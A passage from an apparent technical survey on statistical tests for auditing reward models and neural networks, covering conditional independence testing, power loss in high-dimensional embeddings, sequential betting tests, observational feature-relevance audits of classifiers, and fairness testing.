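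In the version with annotators' choices, the Type I error rate again depends on how well the generator imitates real prompts. Suppose a language model writes the substitute prompts in a polished style that real users don't have, and the reward model's gaps are half as large for prompts in that style. A correct gap of 2 becomes 1, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31. If most gaps are correct, every redraw has a higher loss than the real prompts, and with 99 redraws the p-value is 0.01. This can happen even if the reward model's preferences stay the same and the annotators' choices didn't depend on the prompts.

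The conditional permutation test avoids artificial prompts, since it only moves real ones between response pairs. It also doesn't need a model of prompts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt given a response pair is proportional to the prompt's overall frequency times the probability that someone would write those responses to it. Every reassignment uses the same prompts and the same pairs, so the overall frequencies cancel and the weight of a reassignment is proportional to

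$$\prod_i P\big(y_{i1}, y_{i2} \mid x_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

where $y_{i1}$ and $y_{i2}$ are the responses in pair $i$ and $x_{\pi(i)}$ is the prompt assigned to them. A language model can estimate these probabilities, though its estimates may not match the process that actually produced the responses.

Long responses remain a problem because they fit very few prompts. If the tokens of a 300-token recipe are on average 0.5 nats less likely under another user's prompt, the whole recipe is less likely by a factor of $e^{150}$, or about $10^{65}$. Almost every permutation the test draws then leaves each prompt with its original response, and the p-value is close to 1 however strongly the reward depends on the prompts. The test has power only for responses that could plausibly answer several of the prompts in the log, such as short answers or answers to closely related questions.

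## Simulations: what happens to power in high dimensions

A permutation test based on HSIC or distance covariance, with suitable kernels, will eventually detect any dependence if the sample keeps growing while the number of dimensions stays fixed. An auditor who embeds prompts, however, might have 500 prompts and 4,096 dimensions. Reddi and colleagues argue that these tests do not perform well on such data, and their simulations support this. Many people had believed the opposite for some years. Gábor Székely, who introduced distance correlation with colleagues, claimed in a tutorial that its power was "very good especially for high dimensions".

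### Fair alternatives

In a simulation, power can rise, fall or stay level as dimension grows, depending on how the simulated effect changes with dimension. Reddi and colleagues illustrate this with the two-sample problem, which is testing whether two groups of vectors come from the same distribution. An auditor could use such a test to compare the embeddings of prompts with large reward gaps to those of prompts with small gaps. The usual kernel statistic, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the distance between the two groups' average feature vectors.

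Suppose that in one dimension both groups are Gaussian with variance 1, and their means are 0 and 1. In $d$ dimensions, the second mean could become $(1,0,\dots,0)$ or $(1,1,\dots,1)$. With $(1,1,\dots,1)$, each added dimension provides more evidence that the groups differ. In one published experiment that used this mean, power hardly fell as $d$ grew. In another, by the same lead author, the mean was $(1,0,\dots,0)$ and power fell rapidly. The choice of mean was not justified in either case.

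Reddi and colleagues call an alternative fair if information stays constant as the dimension grows. This means constant mutual information for independence tests and, for two-sample tests, constant Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. For the Gaussian groups above, the divergence is half the squared distance between the means. It is 0.5 at every $d$ for $(1,0,\dots,0)$, but for $(1,1,\dots,1)$ it reaches 2,048 at $d = 4{,}096$.

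Power fell as dimension increased in all four of their experiments with fair alternatives. It fell for Gaussian groups whose means differed in one coordinate, at every bandwidth they tried from 1 to $d$. The same happened with Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, at bandwidths from 1 to $d^2$. Power also fell for Gaussian groups that differed only in the variance of one coordinate (4 versus 1).

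The fourth experiment tested independence with distance correlation. Two Gaussian vectors were related only through four or eight nonzero off-diagonal entries in their joint covariance matrix. Adding dimensions left those entries and the mutual information unchanged, but the test became less and less likely to detect the dependence.

### Distances become nearly equal

Kernel and distance tests use only the distances between rows, and in high dimensions these distances vary little relative to their size. Let $x$ and $x'$ be independent standard Gaussian vectors. Each coordinate of $x - x'$ has variance 2, so the squared distance $\|x-x'\|^2$ has mean $2d$ and variance $8d$. Its relative spread is

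$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2d} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

The standard deviation of the squared distance between two points is about 45% of its mean at $d = 10$, 14% at $d = 100$ and 2% at $d = 4{,}096$. With a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth equals the typical distance, squared distances within one standard deviation of the mean give kernel values from 0.24 to 0.58 at $d = 10$, but only from 0.36 to 0.38 at $d = 4{,}096$.

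Over such a narrow range, any smooth function of the squared distance is almost a straight line. The squared distance itself splits into three terms:

$$\|x-x'\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|x'\|^2 - 2\,x\cdot x'$$

Centering removes the first two terms because each depends on only one row. The remaining term is a multiple of the linear kernel $x \cdot x'$, which misses many kinds of dependence.

Chakraborty and Zhang describe a 2018 result by Zhu and colleagues showing that if the dimensions of two vectors grow while the sample size stays fixed, distance covariance and HSIC capture only linear dependence between individual components. A distance-correlation test then has no useful power when the vectors are related nonlinearly and no component of one correlates with a component of the other. This is a limiting result, so it doesn't rule out detecting nonlinear dependence when the sample is large relative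 to the dimension.

In a prompt audit, only the embedding is high-dimensional, since the reward gap is one number. A Gaussian kernel on the gap can still capture both its size and its sign, but the test can use only roughly linear functions of the embedding. The test could therefore miss a reward model whose gap is large whenever some embedding coordinate is far from its average in either direction.

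Chakraborty and Zhang address the problem by dividing the coordinates into groups and redefining distance so that the statistic approximates a sum of distance covariances between groups. In their simulations, their statistic detected nonlinear dependence within groups that the usual measures missed. However, the auditor has to choose the groups, and irrelevant groups still add noise.

### Accurate estimates and weak tests

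The belief in good high-dimensional performance came partly from a theorem about estimation. The error of the sample MMD shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the dimension, so it is tempting to conclude that power doesn't depend on dimension either. But under a fair alternative, the true value also shrinks. For two Gaussian groups with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, Reddi and colleagues show that a bandwidth of $\sigma\sqrt d$ gives

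$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}{e\,\sigma^2\,(d+2)}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and means one unit apart, the true value is about 0.03 at $d = 10$ and 0.00009 at $d = 4{,}096$. At $d = 4{,}096$, an estimator that always returned zero would be off by less than 0.0001 but would have no power. Much smaller bandwidths are worse, because the true value then falls exponentially with dimension.

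Removing bias from the statistic doesn't prevent the loss of power in high dimensions. For a fixed sample size, ordinary distance correlation approaches 1 as the dimension grows, even for independent variables, while a corrected version approaches 0. Reddi and colleagues found that the two versions lost power similarly. A permutation test already accounts for the bias, since the shuffled datasets have the same bias.

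For linear kernels, it is easy to calculate the cost of irrelevant dimensions. Suppose prompt embeddings are standard Gaussian vectors, and the reward gap has a variance of 1, a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$ with one coordinate and no relation to the others. HSIC is then the sum of the squared sample covariances between the gap and each coordinate. The relevant coordinate contributes about $\rho^2 = 0.09$, and chance variation in all $d$ coordinates adds noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2d}/n$. The ratio of signal to noise is

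$$\frac{n\rho^2}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

To keep this ratio constant, the sample has to grow with the square root of the dimension, so 100 times as many dimensions require 10 times as many prompts. At the 5% level, the approximate power is:

| Dimensions | 500 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 86% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 98% |
| 4,096 | 13% | 62% |

### Effective dimension

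Real embeddings may fare better than this, because their coordinates are correlated and vary by different amounts. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th principal direction (the directions are uncorrelated and ordered by variance), the effective dimension is

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

For Gaussian vectors, the relative spread of squared distances is $\sqrt{2/d_{\mathrm{eff}}}$, where $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective dimension. If the variances fall as $1/k$, 4,096 dimensions have an effective dimension of only about 48, and the relative spread is 20% instead of the 2% it would be with equal variances. An auditor can roughly estimate the effective dimension by measuring the relative spread $s$ of squared distances between the prompts in the log and computing $2/s^2$.

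A low effective dimension helps only if the reward gap depends on a direction with high variance. In the $1/k$ example with 500 prompts, the test is almost certain to detect a correlation of 0.3 with the first direction, but its power is barely above 5% when the same correlation is with the hundredth. The leading directions of a prompt embedding probably reflect broad topic and language, while the difference between "additive" and "subtractive" may lie in a direction with very little variance.

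### Testing a few chosen features

The simplest remedy is to test only the features the task depends on, such as whether the user asked for a short answer. In the Gaussian example, a test of the relevant coordinate alone has 86% power with 100 prompts. A test of 20 coordinates that include the relevant one has about 99% power with 500 prompts. If the auditor chooses features without looking at the reward gaps, the permutation test keeps its Type I error rate. But if the chosen features are unrelated to the relevant one, the power is only 5%.

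Conditional tests can lose power with even a handful of features. *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations of two older tests that estimate averages by smoothing over nearby rows. With 200 rows, four conditioning dimensions and eight or more dimensions under test, those tests had essentially no power. Zhang, Huang and colleagues instead estimate the averages with neural networks and report strong results on high-dimensional data. The hypothesis they test, that the context doesn't change the average outcome, is weaker than full conditional independence.

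### Learning features on a separate split

An auditor who doesn't know which features matter can learn them on one part of the log and test them on the rest. In the example with 4,096 dimensions and 500 prompts, the auditor could use 250 prompts for learning and 250 for testing. Whether this raises power depends on the learning method's assumptions.

One method uses 250 of the 500 prompts to weight each coordinate by its covariance with the reward gap, then tests the weighted sum on the other 250. The weights are mostly noise, and the power is about 10%, slightly below the 13% of the ordinary test on all 500. Another method picks the coordinate with the strongest correlation. It finds the right one about 83% of the time, and its power is also about 83%.

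The second method does well because it assumes, correctly, that only one coordinate matters. Individual coordinates of a real embedding seldom have such a clear meaning, so 83% is a best case. Learned kernels and neural features also narrow the search, which helps only if they can represent the true dependence and there is enough data to find it. He and colleagues' kernel search reduced missed dependences, but with at most three conditioning variables.

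### Tests trained on simulated data

Another approach is to learn the test from simulated datasets, where it is known whether the variables are dependent. In *Deep-testing*, Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou (2026) train a neural network to distinguish independent samples from dependent ones. The network's input is a picture of the scatter plot, the values of nineteen dependence measures, or both. They run the trained network on many new independent samples and set the rejection threshold so that at most 5% of the outputs exceed it, which puts the Type I error rate very near the nominal 5%. In a large simulation study, the method had higher overall power than all nineteen competitors.

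This test takes only two one-dimensional continuous variables, so it doesn't solve the problem of dimension. An auditor could reduce each prompt to one number and then use the test for its power to detect complicated relations.

Duong, Hoang and Nguyen (2025), in *Amortized Conditional Independence Testing*, train a transformer to test conditional independence for multidimensional variables. Their network, ACID, takes a dataset as input and returns one number. To get a p-value, they compare this number with a smooth curve fitted to the outputs for conditionally independent training datasets. They report that ACID performs better than existing tests, including KCI, even with sample sizes and numbers of dimensions absent from training.

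The calibration is only as good as the match between the simulations and the real data. Shah and Peters's theorem also applies to neural tests, so a network with useful power must have a high false positive rate on some null distributions. A log of prompts and responses could easily contain relations that the simulator never produced, so ACID needs the same check on artificial logs that KCI does.

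### SplitKCI

SplitKCI, the modification of KCI by Pogodin and colleagues, aims at false positives from regression error. When it compares two rows, it predicts the reward gap of each with a different regression, fitted on a separate half of the training data:

$$\big\langle \phi(a_i)-\hat m_1(c_i),\; \phi(a_j)-\hat m_2(c_j)\big\rangle$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature map for the reward gap, and $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_2$ are the two predictions from the response features $c$. Each regression gets half as much data, but regression error falls so slowly with sample size that having independent errors helps more than the smaller samples hurt. The other regression, which predicts the context from the responses, can use extra prompts and responses that nobody has scored.

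Pogodin and colleagues tested SplitKCI at the 5% level, using 100 training sets per setting and 100 test sets per training set. In the first task, the conditioning variable was a point on a circle, and the other two variables were noisy copies of it. With 100 test rows, SplitKCI's Type I error approached 5% faster than KCI's as the training rows increased from 100 to 1,000, and both tests had nearly 100% power. In a harder version, one variable contained the square of the noise. SplitKCI kept high power, while the generalized covariance measure almost never rejected because the residuals were dependent but uncorrelated. SplitKCI reached the intended Type I error only when both regressions had more data.

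SplitKCI has slightly less power than KCI but produces fewer false positives. Some of KCI's apparent power comes from its bias, which makes it reject the null hypothesis more often whether or not a dependence exists.

The tests had more trouble when the conditioning variable had many dimensions. One task used a 40-dimensional conditioning variable, single numbers for the other two variables, and 200 test rows. Neither KCI nor SplitKCI achieved the intended error rates on this task, although both did far better than two regression-based competitors. CIRCE, a related test that omits one of the two regressions, did best. In the circle task, however, CIRCE missed about 90% of real dependences once it had enough training data to control its false positives. A 4,096-dimensional response embedding has about a hundred times as many dimensions as the 40-dimensional conditioning variable.

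### Testing by betting

A sequential test lets an auditor check the result after every batch of data and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, build such a test from KCI. It starts with a wealth of 1. Before batch $t$, the procedure chooses the fraction $\lambda_t$ of its wealth to bet and a payoff rule, using earlier batches only. The batch then determines the payoff $V_t$ and the new wealth:

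$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(1+\lambda_t V_t)$$

If the payoff averages zero or less under the null hypothesis, the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Rejecting when wealth reaches 20 thus keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, however often the auditor checks. If the auditor bets half the wealth on each batch and each payoff is 1, wealth passes 20 after eight batches.

He and Sutherland's test, SKCI, uses a payoff that is high when the residuals in a new batch show the same pattern as those in earlier data. It divides this payoff by the strength of the earlier pattern, so even a weak dependence gives a payoff near 1 with enough data. SKCI also learns the kernel for the conditioning variable as data arrive. In a simulation with three conditioning variables, where a different variable drove each part of the problem, SKCI had reliable power and reasonable Type I error, while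 the competing tests missed the dependence or had far too many false positives.

The task closest to an embedding audit used simulated recordings from the brain of a moving animal. One variable was the activity of 100 head-direction cells, which fire according to where the animal is facing. The other was the activity of 100 conjunctive cells, which respond to both heading and location. The test had to decide whether the two groups of cells were still related given four numbers that describe heading and position. He and Sutherland used batches of 20 rows and 100 runs. They compared SKCI with three other sequential tests:

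| Test | Type I error | Power |
|---|---|---|
| SKCI | Tightly controlled | High |
| e-CRT | Well controlled | Grew much more slowly |
| DAVT | Far too high when it learned only from arriving data | Almost none when trained on 3,000 extra samples |
| EC2ST | Far too high | Not meaningful with so many false positives |

With 100 runs, an observed false positive rate between about 1% and 9% is consistent with a true rate of 5%. The task is also easier than its 200 cells suggest. The conditioning variable has only four dimensions, and the cells in each group respond to the same few quantities, so their effective dimension is probably low. SKCI used linear kernels for both groups, which suits this kind of data.

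Another task was to test whether a full image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 dimensions, provided information about an object's shape beyond what a crop showed. He and Sutherland used a neural network to compress each full image to 16 numbers before applying SKCI. All the tests had high power, but when the crop contained the whole object, the competitors' false positive rates rose toward 100%, while SKCI's stayed much lower. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because the tests also differed in other ways.

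SKCI's error guarantee is approximate when it has to estimate the regressions. If the average payoff under the null could be as high as $U_t$ in batch $t$, He and Sutherland's upper bound on the Type I error of a 5% test is

$$0.05 \times \exp\Big(\sum_t \lambda_t U_t\Big)$$

With half the wealth at stake and $U_t = 0.01$, the bound on the false rejection rate is 6.4% after 50 batches and 61% after 500. The bound may be loose, because in the paper's long simulations most false rejections came early and the total then leveled off.

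With query access, the auditor can avoid fitting these regressions. In *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026) study bets on how much a model's loss changes when a random substitute replaces one of its inputs. As with the holdout randomization test, the guarantee is exact only if the substitute prompts follow the distribution of real prompts given the response. The bet depends only on the change in loss, which is a single number however many dimensions the prompt embedding has.

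Reducing the data to a loss discards information, so in theory a test based on the full conditional distribution is more powerful. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues show that the simpler, loss-based test can still be more powerful in practice, because errors in estimating a high-dimensional distribution may reduce power more than discarding the information does.

Suppose the loss is 1 minus the reward model's win probability for the response the annotator chose, and redrawing the prompts raises this loss by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With the best fixed bet, log wealth grows by about $0.05^2 / \big(2(0.3^2+0.05^2)\big) = 0.0135$ per comparison, so wealth reaches 20 after roughly 220 comparisons.

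### A few hundred prompts

An auditor with a few hundred or a few thousand prompts can still run a permutation test on full embeddings. High dimension doesn't raise the test's Type I error rate, so a rejection is still evidence of dependence. But at 13% power, a failure to reject is hardly any evidence either way, because it happens 87% of the time when the dependence exists and 95% of the time when it doesn't.

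The auditor can estimate power before looking at the real reward gaps. To do this, the auditor keeps the actual embeddings, generates artificial gaps that depend on a chosen feature of the prompt with the smallest strength that would matter, and counts how often the test rejects. The auditor should repeat this for several features, including subtle ones, because power can differ between them. If the test detects an artificial dependence on topic 95% of the time but one on the word "not" only 8% of the time, a failure to reject on the real gaps is evidence against a dependence on topic of that strength but almost no evidence against a dependence on negation.

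For the main test with 500 prompts, a short list of task-relevant features chosen in advance is usually better than a 4,096-dimensional embedding. With 2,000 or more prompts, setting half aside to learn features becomes reasonable. Conditioning on a full response embedding is much harder to defend, because the kernel tests already failed with 40 dimensions at comparable sample sizes. An auditor who has only a log would do better to condition on a few measured features, such as length and format, and accept that the conclusion holds only relative to those features. An auditor with query access can substitute prompts and measure the change in win probability, which requires no embedding.

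## Observational audits of trained networks

Researchers have applied conditional independence tests to the recorded outputs of neural networks, mostly image classifiers, to find out which features the networks use. *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020) introduced the method, which tests whether a network's output is independent of a named feature, such as the size of an object in a photograph, given the correct label. The auditor needs a table of feature, output and label values but doesn't need access to the network's weights.

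If the test did not condition on the label, it would report far too many dependencies. Photographs of sheep usually show grass, and a good classifier gives them high scores for "sheep". Grass and score are therefore correlated across all photographs, even if the classifier looks only at the animal. Comparing only photographs of sheep removes this source of correlation.

### Training and prediction as a causal model

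Reimers and colleagues describe machine learning as a structural causal model, in which every variable is a function of its direct causes and independent noise. The label affects both the training set and the features of any new example. The training set and randomness in the training algorithm determine the network's weights. The weights and some of the new example's features determine the output. This leaves open whether the named feature is among those that determine the output.

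The argument relies on Reichenbach's common cause principle: if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or a third variable causes both. It proceeds by elimination:

1. The output can't cause the feature, because the network computes the output after the image already exists.
2. In the model, only the label could cause both the feature and the output, and conditioning on the label removes its influence.
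3. If the feature and the output are still dependent given the label, the feature must be a cause of the output.

The main assumption, made in the second step, is that nothing except the label makes the named feature vary together with other features that the network reads. Reimers and colleagues build this into the model by grouping the other features into a set that is independent of the named one. Concluding that a feature is irrelevant also requires enough data and a test that can detect the kind of dependence in question. The method can't distinguish a feature from an invertible transformation of it, such as an object's size from the logarithm of its size.

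A toy example meets the main assumption. The images showed either a box or a cross, with independent noise in every pixel. Seven small pixel patterns occurred in every box and in no cross. The network had a single six-pixel filter, so it could learn only one pattern. Reimers and colleagues could identify that pattern by inspecting the filter. All seven patterns predicted the output almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of at least 0.978. After conditioning on the class, only the pattern in the filter was still related to the output. Its p-value was 0.000 to three decimals, while the p-values for the other six patterns ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

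### Objects, birds and skin lesions

Reimers and colleagues tested a pretrained classifier on MS COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labeled object. They used RCOT, a fast approximation of KCI, at a significance level of 0.001. An object's area was relevant for 73 of the 80 classes, its vertical position for 51 and its horizontal position for 10. The low count for horizontal position makes sense because the training procedure flipped images left to right at random. The count for vertical position is harder to interpret, since objects low in a photograph also tend to be closer and to have different backgrounds.

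The seven classes for which area seemed irrelevant included toasters and hair dryers. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network may recognize these objects from their surroundings. But each of these two classes has fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267 per class, so the test may have lacked power.

Low power is an even more likely explanation for their result on birds. They tested whether a network that distinguishes white-crowned from white-throated sparrows uses the yellow patches near the bill or the white throat, which are the main differences between the species. The p-values for the area and color of these markings were between 0.33 and 0.45, and they concluded that the network used neither marking. But the sample had only 120 images, and at that size even an ordinary correlation test has 80% power only if the true correlation is at least about 0.25.

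Conditioning on the label can also hide a feature that the network uses. Suppose a network relies only on whether a yellow patch is present, and every bird of one species has the patch and no bird of the other does. The patch's presence then doesn't vary within a species, so the test can't detect that the network uses it, however many images there are.

Their last experiment shows why an auditor might want an observational test. Dermatologists use the symmetry of a skin lesion in diagnosis, but editing a photograph to make a lesion symmetric also changes its area, border and color. The observational test, which needs no editing, detected a relationship between symmetry and a network's score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022), but not between symmetry and its score for melanoma (p = 0.632).

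### Facial symmetry and expression classifiers

In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) used the method to study why networks that recognize facial expressions perform poorly on people with one-sided facial palsy, whose nerve damage prevents them from moving both halves of the face equally. The study covers 17 classifiers, built from seven network designs and trained on four datasets.

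The images show 36 healthy volunteers (288 images) and 36 patients (503 images), all of whom tried to imitate a happy expression. The six networks trained on FER2013, one of the datasets, recognized the expression in an average of 97% of the volunteers' images but only 58% of the patients'.

The output under test was each network's raw score for "happy". Büchner and colleagues measured symmetry in two ways: whether the person had palsy, and how similar the two halves of the face were according to LPIPS, a learned measure of image similarity. Because no conditional independence test is reliable for every distribution, they used three:

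- Conditional HSIC extends the kernel measure HSIC to conditional dependence.
- CMIknn estimates conditional mutual information from nearest neighbors, and shuffles values among rows with similar conditioning variables to obtain a p-value.
- FCIT checks whether decision trees predict one variable better when they have the other variable as well as the conditioning variable.

They combined the results by majority vote at a significance level of 0.01. Across 17 networks and two measures of symmetry, 33 of the 34 votes showed a dependence. The exception was a network called DAN, trained on the RAF-DB dataset, for which the presence of palsy had no significant relation to the score.

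A majority vote protects against the weaknesses of a single test, but not against a problem in the data that affects all three tests. The volunteers and the patients sat in front of different cameras. The patients were also more often women (28 of 36, compared with 19 of 36). The 791 images come from only 72 people, so they provide less evidence than 791 independent images would.

### False rejections and false acceptances

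The diagram shows why the cameras matter. Solid arrows are known effects, and the dotted arrow is the effect in question. U stands for anything besides the label that affects both features, such as which group a person belongs to.

```
             label
            /     \
           v       v
 asymmetry <-- U --> camera
          .         |
           . ?      |
            v       v
          network output
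```

Suppose that, among images with the same label, the output changes by $a$ when a face is asymmetric and by $b$ when the image comes from the patients' camera. All patients have asymmetric faces and were photographed with that camera, while neither is true of any volunteer. The average difference between the groups is then $a + b$, and only this sum can be estimated from the recorded data.

| Effect of asymmetry ($a$) | Effect of camera ($b$) | Difference between groups | Verdict on asymmetry |
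|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0 | -2 | Used (correct) |
| 0 | -2 | -2 | Used (wrong) |
| -2 | 2 | 0 | Not used (wrong) |

The first two networks produce identical data, so no test on these data can tell them apart, even with unlimited images. The third network uses asymmetry, but the camera's effect cancels it. An auditor who recorded which camera took each image could condition on that too, unless one camera took all the patients' images and the other took all the volunteers'. There would then be no variation in palsy to test among images from the same camera.

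### Synthetic interventions on symmetry

Büchner and colleagues therefore changed symmetry directly. They generated 200 artificial faces with a 3D model that kept the camera, lighting, pose and identity fixed. For each face, they scaled the movement of the left half from full (symmetric) to none (asymmetric) in ten steps, while the expression developed over 90 time points. They then measured the average change in a network's output per step toward symmetry. To get a p-value, they shuffled the outputs among symmetry levels at the same time point.

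Greater symmetry raised the average output for all 17 networks and all six emotions tested. The effect ranged from 0.02 percentage points per step, for fear in one network, to 3.7 points per step, for surprise in another. Even the smallest effect was statistically significant for all 200 faces.

The intervention also helps explain the one non-significant vote. On the artificial faces, DAN's accuracy for "happy" fell from 94.5% with full symmetry to 30% with none. On the real images, it was more accurate for patients (54%) than for volunteers (32%). Asymmetry may have lowered its score for patients while something else about their images raised it, as in the third row of the table. PosterV2, another network trained on RAF-DB, shows the same reversal in accuracy, although the tests did find a dependence for it.

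In the synthetic experiment, freezing the left half of a smile makes the face asymmetric but also removes half of the smile, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of symmetry. Comparing a full smile on one side with a half-strength smile on both would separate the two effects. Büchner and colleagues also chose the expression that maximized each network's output at full symmetry, so almost any change to the face would tend to lower the output. The artificial faces also differ from the networks' training photographs. The experiment does establish that the movement of one half of the face affects the output, which the real images alone could not.

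### Tests of named concepts

An auditor can apply the same idea to concepts that people can name. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, tested eight vision-language models, which represent images and text as vectors in a shared space. The similarity between the vector for an image and the vector for a word such as "stripes" measures how strongly the model detects that concept in the image. Two of their tests check whether the model's score for a class is independent of a concept, one overall and the other given the remaining concepts. A third test checks this for a single image.

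The tests use betting, and concepts whose tests reject sooner rank as more important. To limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5% when testing 20 concepts, Teneggi and Sulam require a wealth of 400 for the first rejection, 200 for the second, and so on.

The method was tested on photographs of animals, using ten attributes that each species has and ten that it lacks. When the test did not condition on the other concepts, an average of 65% of the ten highest-ranked concepts were attributes the animal has. With conditioning, the average was 57%. Random ranking would give 50%. These figures are only a rough check, because a model can reasonably use the absence of an attribute as evidence.

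Such a test can find dependence on a feature that the network need not use, as one of Teneggi and Sulam's controlled experiments shows. They trained a network to count colored digits in artificial images, with over 99% accuracy. By design, the number of red threes in an image was related to the number of green fives. For images with at least one orange three, the test nearly always found that the predicted number of red threes depended on the number of green fives. A method that highlights influential pixels marked only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam treat this as a limitation of the highlighting method, but a network that doesn't use the green fives would give the same test result, because changing their number also changes how many red threes an image is likely to contain. Conditioning on the true number of red threes, as in Reimers and colleagues' method, would remove this source of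 dependence.

Their experiments also include a clear case of false acceptance. In a simulation with a real conditional dependence, the test with a linear kernel never rejected conditional independence, however strong the dependence was. The same test detected the dependence with a Gaussian kernel.

### Fairness given the true outcome

Fairness researchers test a hypothesis of the same form. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) defines separation, or equalized odds, as independence between a predictor's output and a protected attribute, such as race, given the true outcome. For yes-or-no predictions, this means that every group has the same true positive and false positive rates.

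*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tests this condition for models that predict whether people will commit another crime. It compares the two rates between Black and white people with separate one-sided t-tests, each at the 2.5% level, and finds a significant violation for every model. He and Sutherland tested whether car insurance premiums depend on the share of minority residents in a neighborhood, given the driver's risk. Although they audited insurers' prices rather than a neural network, their check on false positives is relevant to both kinds of audit. They shuffled premiums among drivers with similar risk to remove any real dependence, and two of the rival tests still found a significant dependence almost every time.

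A model that never receives race as an input can still violate equalized odds by using correlated features such as address, so a violation doesn't show that the model uses race. The unequal error rates may be a fairness harm regardless of their cause, but an audit of ignored context has to identify the cause.

An auditor with query access can change the attribute directly. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) does this for 11 language models by swapping features such as names in short case descriptions and counting how often the decision flips. The null hypothesis is a flip rate of at most 5%, which allows for noise from reading the models' answers.

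The study also compares each swap with 20 random word replacements. A case counts as a win if the swap flips the decision and at least one random replacement doesn't. A win rate above 55% counts as evidence of a systematic effect. This criterion is very strict, because a model that changed 30% of its decisions when the name changed, and none after random replacements, would have a win rate of 30%.

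### From image labels to human ratings

No published audit seems to have applied Reimers and colleagues' test to a reward model. Doing so would mean replacing the output with the score, the named feature with a requirement stated in the prompt, such as "answer briefly", and the label with a human rating. The causal structure would then be different, because a rating is an effect of both the prompt and the response, whereas an image's label helps determine what the image contains.

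This difference can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier example, the first reward model gives 1 to responses of the requested length, the second gives 1 to every long response, and both give 0 otherwise. Half the prompts ask for a long answer and half for a short one, responses are long or short at random, and raters call a response good exactly when its length matches the request. The table shows whether each model's score depends on the request.

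| Conditioning on | Model that follows the request | Model that always prefers long |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Independent | Independent |
| The human rating | Independent | Dependent |
| The response's length | Dependent | Independent |

Among responses that raters call good, the first model's score is always 1, so it can't vary with the request. The second model's score is 1 if the prompt asked for a long answer and 0 if it asked for a short one, because every good response has the requested length. Conditioning on the rating therefore makes the first model appear to ignore its prompt, though it uses it, and makes the second appear to use a prompt it ignores. Real ratings are noisier, so the reversal would be less complete, but conditioning on them would still distort the result.

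Conditioning on the response gives the right verdicts, at least when length is the only feature that matters. For real responses, the auditor might condition on an embedding of the text. Thams and Lundborg calculate how much false dependence this can create. If the score $A$ and the requirement $B$ are independent given the full text, the correlation between their residuals after adjusting for the embedding is, in absolute value,

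$$|\rho| = |\lambda|\sqrt{R_A^2\,R_B^2}$$

Here $R_A^2$ and $R_B^2$ are the shares of the residual variance in $A$ and $B$ that the full text would explain, and $\lambda$ is the correlation between the parts that the embedding misses.

A reward model that ignores its prompt is an unfavorable case because its score depends only on the response. Unless the embedding already determines the score, the full text explains all the residual variance, so $R_A^2$ is 1. If $R_B^2$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the false correlation is about 0.06. With 2,000 rows, a test at the 5% level would reject about 80% of the time.

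Thams and Lundborg propose a test that allows for a declared maximum value of the square root. In this example, that maximum would have to be at least 0.32, so the test could detect only a strong dependence. When they generated text with a language model so that the null hypothesis was exactly true, every embedding they tried, including the model's own internal states, biased the ordinary test.

*Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* contains the closest published analogue to a reward-model audit, an examination of the preferences of a language model that judges other models' responses. The test first fits a model to part of the data to predict the judge's preferences from length and other recorded features. In the remaining data, it links each example to those with the most similar embeddings and multiplies the prediction errors of each linked pair. If content matters beyond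 the recorded features, similar examples tend to have errors of the same sign, so the products tend to be positive. The test found that both the judge's preferences and human quality ratings depended on content.

That result concerns the content of responses, not whether the judge uses the prompt. To audit a reward model's use of context, one could link examples with similar prompts and use the reward gap between the longer and shorter response as the outcome. This avoids embedding the conditioning variables, but an unrecorded feature of the responses could still cause a rejection.

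If the test does not reject, the requirement may never have mattered to the raters. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022) offer a way to check this in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*. They train one network on all the features and another with the features of interest masked, then compare the two networks' losses on separate data. Their null hypothesis is that the best possible predictor does equally well without those features. Rejecting it would show that the requirement helps predict human ratings, and therefore that there was something for a reward model to learn, but not whether any existing reward model had learned it.

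## Controlled training experiments on reward models

In most audits of trained networks, nobody knows in advance which inputs the network uses, so nobody can check whether a test's result is correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the reward model themselves, either on data with a planted misleading cue or on a task whose correct reward they have specified. They can then check whether a diagnostic finds the flaw, and whether a reward model that depends more on its prompt is also more accurate on new prompts.

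### Simulated robots with known rewards

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) is an early systematic study of this kind, using simulated robots rather than language models. The three tasks were moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. Each task has a known reward function, which the researchers used to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements. They trained a reward model on those labels and then trained a policy on the learned reward.

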